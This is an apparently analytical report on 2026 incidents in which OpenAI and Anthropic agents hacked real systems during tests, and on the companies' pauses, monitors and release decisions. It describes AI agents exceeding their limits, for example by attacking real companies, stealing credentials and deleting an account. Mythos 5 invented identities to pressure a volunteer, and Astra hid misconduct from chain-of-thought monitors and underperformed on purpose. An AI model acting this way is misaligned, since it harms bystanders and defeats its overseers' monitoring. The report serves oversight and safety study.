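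Clearer instructions might not have helped much either. OpenAI had told the agents to use only one specified weakness in each target. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, although they recognised that it was out of bounds and unethical. A few refused. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI had intended, as long as nobody took it to mean the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

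The investigators had far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the perspective of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad numbers are fairly secure because the investigators could check them against the message board, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

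METR and Redwood reached no conclusion about OpenAI's conduct. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its investigation and its plans for preventing another breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR gave it as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data it saw dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not assess the sighting in May, which came before both periods. The alert of 27 June fell within METR's dates, but the investigators' questions did not cover it.

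Shortly after the July disclosure, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents and allow independent investigation of the root causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The full proposal covered how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The agreement with OpenAI left out both, so OpenAI's account of its training faults rests on its own analysis. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

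A regulator might be able to ask questions that the investigators could not, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach.

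## July to September 2026: OpenAI pauses training, then releases Astra

Four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, outside experts argued that the company's own rules already required it to stop developing the models responsible. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but the only model it rated Critical was a different one, Astra. It released Astra within a month of first suspecting that the rating might apply.

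### The July dispute over the Critical threshold

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quoted several people who thought the models in the breach had reached the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the internal prototype looked "awfully like" a model that met the cybersecurity criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the policy supported that view. The model had worked by itself over a weekend, tried different attacks on Hugging Face and combined several previously unknown flaws.

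Johnson acknowledged that the wording left OpenAI some room for interpretation. One route to Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". On a strict reading, the model must show it can exploit even the most serious flaws, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. It was unclear whether the flaws used in the breach were that serious.

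The other route, devising a new strategy for attacking hardened targets given only a broad goal, does not depend on severity. The critics' case is stronger here because the agents had chosen their own target and found their own way in. OpenAI could still have replied that the systems the agents entered were not hardened, or that the strategy was not new.

OpenAI made neither argument. When Fortune asked whether the models met the Critical standard, a spokesperson said only that it was conducting a thorough review, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). On 1 September the company said Astra was the first model it was designating Critical, so it had evidently never given the prototype that rating.

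The omission made little difference to the prototype, because OpenAI ended all training and use of it on 25 July. But with a Critical rating, the company would have had to specify safeguards for such models about two weeks before it raised the question for Astra. The rating would also have cast doubt on continued work with models of similar ability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

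Johnson also returned to the February dispute over misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had argued then that its model lacked long-range autonomy, but that defence was hard to apply to agents that had reportedly worked independently for days.

### The finding of 7 August

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra, which it was preparing for release. It said Astra had played no part in the breach, Axios reported. OpenAI said it would expand its testing, slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also informed the White House, which was drawing up a process for evaluating models before release. An official described the notice as voluntary.

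By then, OpenAI had paused much of its reinforcement learning (RL). The pause began on 25 July and lasted two weeks, so it probably ended around 8 August, a day after the announcement about Astra. OpenAI later said it paused this training after the breach to strengthen its research systems, so the pause was a response to the breach rather than a result of the Critical rule.

OpenAI first described the pause in detail on 18 August. It had covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for customers, including some training for Astra, while work on customer products continued. Smaller training runs were continuing at the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run and many other Astra and cybersecurity workloads were still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development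 over safety concerns.

The large training run that OpenAI held back was meant for future versions of Astra, so the delay slowed those versions but not the one customers received in September. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

It is debatable whether this was the halt that the framework requires. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and stopped parts of it, but never announced a complete stop. It could argue that being unable to rule out a Critical rating is different from giving one. However, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that rating, and the same caution would have meant treating Astra as Critical from 7 August. OpenAI did treat Astra as Critical for security purposes, requiring its strictest protections for all Astra work. It could also argue that the obligation to halt ends once suitable safeguards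 have been specified, and that it was already specifying them.

### What had to change before work resumed

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. The company says it restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume.

The new requirements began with a stronger sandbox for any work that ran code written by a model. OpenAI also separated risky work from the internet, so that an agent that took over one program or supporting service would not automatically have a way out. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, like the one agents had taken over before the breach, and reduced standing access to its systems. It also began using its own models to look for weaknesses in the barriers.

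OpenAI expanded monitoring, requiring it for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. From 7 August, the requirement also covered all tool use by Astra, including everyday use by employees. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole course of its work.

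OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model added about 20% to the computing needed to run it. This estimate covers only the computing used to run monitored models, so the total cost of training did not necessarily rise by a fifth. But every monitored test requires the extra computing, while the pause happened only once.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after detection. That would still be a much faster response than on 19 July, when staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after an alert.

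OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of Astra and restricted access to them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published at launch, describes new alignment tests that an Astra model must pass before employees can use it. OpenAI then limits the model's use for an initial period before making it widely available inside the company.

OpenAI wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the company had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the breach, excluding the cost of delayed training. Outsiders had little basis for judging whether the changes were enough. Forlini pointed out on 18 August that OpenAI had not yet published its technical account of the breach, which appeared on 26 August, two days before the large run restarted. OpenAI had set the conditions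 for restarting and announced that it had met them, without mentioning any outside approval.

OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters there was "an incredible feeling of urgency" about raising standards and preparing for similar developments at other companies.

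### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

While training was paused, OpenAI also reorganised the staff who assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but Constantin argued that no single team could now see all the risks together.

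OpenAI rejected the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article, acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

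Both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle separate kinds of risk, but they disagree about whether these people still form a team. Jain's role means that at least one executive receives all the findings, which answers part of Constantin's criticism. But before the July breach, several groups had seen parts of the problem without connecting them, and dividing risk assessment by subject could make that mistake easier to repeat. OpenAI was still able to raise the alarm about Astra about a week after the reorganisation.

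### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its main evidence came from tests in which Astra attacked widely used, well-defended software. Experts supervised the model but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and built working attacks on both. It took 29 hours to succeed against a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

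Astra also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model could have encountered some of the flaws during training. On flaws that became public after its training data ended, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests by Irregular, the outside testing firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, while Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

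OpenAI seems to have interpreted the threshold fairly broadly. Its summary of why Astra qualified described a model that could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", but left out the words "of all severity levels". OpenAI also didn't publish a demonstration covering every level. This broad reading was sensible, because waiting for exhaustive proof would defeat the purpose of a warning threshold.

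But it makes OpenAI's silence in July harder to defend. If successes in a laboratory were enough to classify Astra as Critical, OpenAI should at least have published an assessment of the prototype's real attack. The two cases may differ, since browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software and the prototype's targets may have been easier. OpenAI could have made that argument when the experts raised the question.

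### The evidence for release

On 3 September, 27 days after the first finding and two days after confirming the rating, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. A limited group of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own leading models in the same week.

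OpenAI's safety case had to cover both misuse of Astra by criminals and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The main result on misuse came from a test of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model break its rules. In that test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers that screen customers' conversations, so the result shows how well the model resists by itself. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over Sol, because the prompts came from programs that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. As a check, half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. Even so, about one attempt in twelve succeeded, and users can try again after a failed attempt.

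With the other safeguards switched on, four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But the company's own automated searches found new ways to get help with attacks. OpenAI said it had added protections against them and was still testing whether those protections worked.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI reused ExploitGym, the evaluation its models had been taking when they broke into Hugging Face. It selected the hardest problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding systems. Sol and Astra both ran in a simulated environment without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Sol tried to use the shortcut in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases, but OpenAI wanted it to fail rather than use the shortcut.

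OpenAI wrote that it had not trained Astra on traps built for this test, although its training penalised cheating on other tasks. If so, Astra generalised from that training to an unfamiliar situation, which is better evidence than if it had learned to avoid one particular trap. But the published comparison is with Sol, which ran only a small share of the agents in the July breach, so it does not show how the prototype that ran most of them would have behaved.

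Another test replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, simulating the computer systems' responses. Monitors flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and Sol 73 times, though they flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a login credential and used it to read Slack messages without permission.

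### What the tests could not establish

A score of zero on the shortcut test does not rule out rare failures. If Astra failed as rarely as Anthropic's models had, about once in 23,500 test runs, OpenAI would need roughly 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The test also covered only two planted services, and only during unusually hard hacking problems. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of these limits and said that the absence of failures did not establish reliability in other settings.

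The UK government's AI Security Institute obtained a less reassuring result before the launch. It simulated hard hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited access more explicitly. Astra sometimes considered the limits of its task and then went ahead anyway.

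No real systems were at risk, and Astra often suspected this, so it may have attacked only because it believed the targets were simulated. The institute acknowledged that this would weaken its findings and was running further experiments. But it noted that models from another developer had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking real systems, so such a belief is a weak safeguard.

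A model can also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. When Astra used the most reasoning, about half of its responses mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo saw little misconduct, but because of this suspicion and the short testing period, it did not consider the low rates of misconduct substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

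### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI had made chain-of-thought monitoring a central condition for resuming its work. Its tests then showed that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misconduct than Sol's. Astra tended to write shorter explanations and sometimes left out the evidence a monitor needed. It was also much better at controlling what it wrote. Astra followed OpenAI's instructions about how to write its reasoning in 60.9% of medium-length examples, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

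The AI Security Institute found that Astra could also do much more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes this way, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute could still generally understand what Astra wrote, but found more phrases whose meaning was unclear. It did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

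In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes succeeded in hiding misconduct when told to, even from parts of the monitoring system the company was using. Testers also told it to do badly on a test without revealing that this was deliberate, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect such behavior reliably. In one experiment, merely telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning led it to write less. Monitors that could also see its actions did much better, and Astra seemed unable to hide its reasoning on tasks it could complete only by writing that reasoning down.

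Outsiders suspected that the way OpenAI built the model had caused the problem. Fast Company Middle East described growing concern in the security community over reports that Astra did more of its reasoning internally instead of in readable text. OpenAI said it was still investigating why Astra had become so good at controlling its written reasoning, but was "quite confident" that changes to the model's architecture were not responsible. That statement did not directly address the concern that Astra could do more without writing its reasoning down.

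OpenAI called the decline serious but released Astra anyway, arguing that good alignment was the main protection and that Astra was better aligned than Sol. But some of the evidence for Astra's alignment also depended on its written reasoning. In the replay of staff coding tasks, for example, OpenAI judged misconduct partly by reading what the model wrote. If Astra reveals less, a monitor may report fewer problems even when the model's behaviour has not improved. Tests that measure actions, such as the one with the planted shortcut, are stronger evidence because they do not have this weakness.

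The company promised not to accept further deterioration "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it found new ways to show that its models were aligned.

### The Safety and Security Committee's part

According to OpenAI's system card, the Safety Advisory Group recommended accepting the safeguards, and the company's leadership determined that they were sufficient. The card's account of the launch decision does not mention the SSC.

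The Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026) described the committee as having the final say over new models, including Astra. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer questions about his position.

The committee did not prevent the release, but its role is otherwise unclear. It may have examined the evidence and approved the release, asked for changes in private, or not objected. Its silence does not prove that it was passive, because it had requested earlier delays and the public never learned when or why. But Astra was the first model to receive OpenAI's highest danger rating, and even a short statement of what the committee had reviewed would have made its oversight more credible.

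On 9 September OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano would join the committee. While at OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop a widely used method of training models from human feedback. He then founded a nonprofit research centre and advised the US government on AI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation specified that he would be a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer on the company's board. He therefore appears to be the second nonprofit-only director that OpenAI had promised California and Delaware.

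Christiano said he thought there was a substantial risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His appointment added to the committee's expertise, but it came six days after the decision on Astra.

### A costly delay or a late one

The framework did have some effect. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, kept many workloads paused and delayed parts of the model's release. These measures cost money and slowed research while competitors were launching models. OpenAI also expected its safeguards to interrupt some customers' legitimate work. It announced that its next product might be Critical, which a company determined to ignore its policy would have been unlikely to do.

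The dates nevertheless suggest that OpenAI applied the framework late. It paused training because of the breach, two weeks before it publicly mentioned a Critical rating for any model. It never explained why the prototype had not received one. OpenAI was still deciding what safeguards a Critical model needed when the rule became relevant, and it released Astra before announcing a completed revision of the framework.

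The speed of the work does not by itself show that the safeguards were inadequate, because much of the engineering had begun in July. OpenAI never published an original launch date for Astra, so the length of the delay is unknown and can't be inferred from the 27 days between the first finding and the release. The greater weakness of the process is that OpenAI set the standard during those weeks and then judged for itself that it had met it.

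Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, because the new model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said it was more prone to deception and to going beyond its instructions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be responsible for making it.

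## July to September 2026: Anthropic changes its account of its own incidents

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. The same day it found runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, and it made them public on 30 July.

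In July 2026, Anthropic mostly blamed the test set-up for the incidents. Less than six weeks later, in September, it concluded that the models themselves had been misaligned. This finding was more serious because selected customers were already using one of the models.

### Four incidents and a British one

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions stated that the model had no internet access, which was false, and set no limits on where it could search.

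In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to crack its assigned target, found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, published the malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes these all belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner exposed its login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet must be simulated.

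The third case involved an unreleased research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model searched for other machines and broke into a real company's system. It stopped when it recognised the company's name.

Anthropic found a fourth case in August, while gathering records for METR. Its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the session going, and it eventually broke into an unrelated organisation's systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases of similar severity, though the search relied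 on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by others.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate case on 4 August. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on and the developers' classifiers off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of a security alert on 28 July.

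The first of these actions happened on 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified what Mythos 5 had done in the company's own tests. Neither AISI's announcement nor Anthropic's July post mentions a warning to other organisations testing the model. An early warning might have prevented the British case.

Anthropic at first treated AISI's case as another problem with testing. It told Axios that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about evaluating such agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). But this time nobody had left internet access open by accident. AISI acknowledged that some of its prompts had misled the agent into treating the task as unsolvable within the rules. In other runs, the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

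### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic argued that its models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones because they had been told they were offline. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

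By 31 August, Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, later called biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic said explicitly that the models' actions were misaligned and withdrew part of its July account. It acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements as evidence of their beliefs.

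Anthropic said it made the error because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a fair excuse, since the affected organisations and other laboratories needed to know, and a thorough analysis took another six weeks. But the company could have published the facts in July without a diagnosis. The diagnosis it gave was also the more comfortable one for a developer, because it placed most of the problem outside the model.

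### The evidence that changed the diagnosis

The main new evidence came from rerunning the models. Researchers cut off the record of an incident at a chosen point, changed some of the evidence the model saw, and let it continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the real internet for a simulation, stronger signs that the internet was real should have made it hold back.

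When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs. Adding signs of a real system raised that share to 88%, but the share of runs in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%, so it must often have acted after writing that the target might be real. Telling it outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of runs.

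Researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

The gap is striking, but the two figures are not fully comparable, because researchers asked the copies a direct question, while the 1% figure covers only remarks that the model made unprompted. The copies also lacked the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false assurance that there was no internet access. Anyone given that assurance would discount some evidence against it. The reruns are more convincing because they kept the context and changed only the facts.

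Other methods gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When researchers interrupted the run to ask whether its actions were causing harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. The figure rose to 27% when they described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic treated these results as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations.

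The reruns also cast doubt on the most hopeful part of the July account, that the research model had backed off after recognising a real company. When researchers restarted the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

Part of the July explanation still holds. When researchers gave the research model a way to abandon the task without penalty, it always did so soon after losing its target. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified reruns, in 23% when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when an operator prohibited it outright. Clearer instructions and a way to abandon the task would probably have prevented a good deal of harm. Anthropic still thinks that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been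 properly sealed off. However, the models' dispositions determined what they did with the open connection.

AISI reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 in its own investigation, published on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated versions of the test, the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The investigation found similar results in models from other companies. AISI had no product to defend, and its result is hard to explain as an honest mistake by the model about its surroundings.

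### How much better the newer models are

Anthropic next built a simulated hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

Anthropic urged caution about the exact rates. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often real work creates such conditions. The environment was a simulation, and whenever the models did serious harm, they had written that it was fake in some respect. Järviniemi and colleagues made less allowance for this, recommending that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning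 mentions a simulation. That seems right for models that cannot reliably tell a simulation from the real thing.

The results for older models make the improvement look less impressive. Opus 4.7 did serious harm in 22% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 21%, both lower rates than those of the two newest models. On this measure, Mythos 5 was unusually bad and its successors returned to roughly the earlier level. Anthropic warned against using the test to rank its models closely. But Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, and an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation, so a rate of around 30% is clearly no assurance that a model would behave well on the real internet.

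A second test is better evidence of real progress. It used ordinary software and data tasks that a model could complete only by crossing its sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a third test, a simplified imitation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's production models took part in the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat took part in 38% of runs.

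XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Anthropic found that its newer models wrote less often that they were in a simulation. This counts against test awareness, though Anthropic's own investigation had just shown that such statements prove little.

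### A model that customers already had

A lab can repair a faulty test fairly easily by closing the connection and running the test again. But if the fault lies in the model's disposition, every customer is using a model with that fault. The new diagnosis therefore raised questions about a release that Anthropic had already approved.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first on tasks meant to teach the model limits, such as an impossible assignment that rewarded it only for accepting failure. It trained the second without these tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. In its tests, the second version was slightly less well aligned, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

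Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". It thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, though it has not found a single root cause. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks showed much less biased reasoning. The company said it would not accept this kind of compromise in more powerful models.

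This release decision shows the conflict between safety and usefulness more directly than most. Anthropic's tests had measured only a small loss, so the company was not overriding a clear warning. However, those tests had never combined an impossible hacking task with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Outside checks did not fill this gap. METR (2026), which published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June, assessed how capable the model was at software and research, not whether it would attack bystanders. Anthropic's own damaging run probably took place before the release, because it was part of the company's regular pre-release tests. If so, Anthropic already had the evidence in its records, but nobody had noticed it.

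Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct an attack. It also said that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the generally available counterpart to Mythos 5, would have blocked all three incidents it analysed in depth. The test models lacked those protections. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* noted that Anthropic also provides Mythos 5 without those classifiers to the organisations doing defensive security work under Project Glasswing. Their work resembles the failed tests much more closely than ordinary office work does.

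At the end of August Anthropic was still preparing rules for these partners, and it did not announce that it was withdrawing the model from them. By then a successor was nearly ready. On 1 September METR (2026) published its contribution to the safety report for Mythos 5.1, eight days before Anthropic completed its new account of the incidents. Moving ahead before the investigation was finished looks hasty, but if Mythos 5.1 was as much better behaved as the tests suggested, giving it to partners was safer than leaving them with the old model.

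### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic described its summer pauses in its 31 August post. AISI, whose own tests had also gone wrong, took longer to resume, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

| Activity | Length of the pause | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal cybersecurity evaluations | From 23 July; "briefly" | Running again by 31 August |
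| Outside organisations' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased Anthropic models | Not disclosed | Resumed by 31 August under new rules |
| Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased Anthropic models | "Several weeks" | Most RL by 31 August; some environments still awaited manual review or a better classifier |
| AISI's highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations | About two months | Most evaluation activity, around 1 October |

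Before restarting its own tests, Anthropic moved the riskiest ones into stronger sandboxes. It also added a monitor. If a model appears to be trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the monitor blocks the model's action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic adapted the monitor for training, where a model might otherwise learn to evade it.

The company also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to accept new rules. By default the sandbox must have no internet access, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. Before the evaluation begins, they should also confirm that the task has a solution and have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. They must monitor runs continuously and end any that go out of bounds.

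One rule is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the sandbox, the instruction still applies, but the claim about access becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it finds is simulated. AISI's tests of OpenAI's Astra suggest that the change helps, because Astra attacked outside targets far less often under an explicit prohibition.

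A prohibition at the start may not last through a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when researchers reminded it of the permitted targets immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The original incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so monitoring is probably more important than the wording of the prohibition.

### The claim that no pause was necessary

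On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Four days later OpenAI gave details of its pause in training. Axios presented the two companies as publicly diverging, with Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious, now insisting that it could continue.

The difference was smaller than it appeared, because Anthropic had also paused some of its training, as it explained on 31 August. The pause followed the July incidents, lasted several weeks and had mostly ended by then. Anthropic gave no dates, but the pause was probably under way, or only just over, when the company said that no pause was needed.

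Strictly speaking, the statements are compatible. Anthropic was talking about pausing its models, whereas it paused a set of risky practice environments while other training could continue. OpenAI had stopped RL on the latest models it meant to sell and kept its largest run on hold until 28 August, which appears to be the greater sacrifice. Neither company said how much computing it had left idle, so outsiders cannot measure the difference. Still, Anthropic had evidently decided that some of its training was too risky to continue under its July protections.

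The claim also depended on the safeguards working. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered, among other protections, an automated system that reviews records of the models' work after the fact. In September the company tested part of this system on its own incidents. That part would probably have missed the worst one. Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated convinced the monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers hid the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50%.

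In Anthropic's defence, it had designed that system mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, and its newer blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The incidents were also far from catastrophic, the risk report's standard. But on 14 August the company expressed confidence in protections it had not finished checking against its most serious failure. It has since promised to make the review system harder to mislead.

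### METR's unfinished part

Anthropic promised an outside review in July. By 9 September it had signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR could examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with its investigators. These terms were much more generous than OpenAI's, which allowed six days on site and a narrow set of questions.

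Eight weeks from that announcement was early November, but METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December. The review may have been extended, since METR had four cases to examine and Anthropic had said METR could have as much time as it needed. In the meantime, Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 rests on its own investigation. An academic quoted in the University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions* welcomed the company's call for a coordinated slowdown but argued that independent scrutiny of training practice "should be the price of it".

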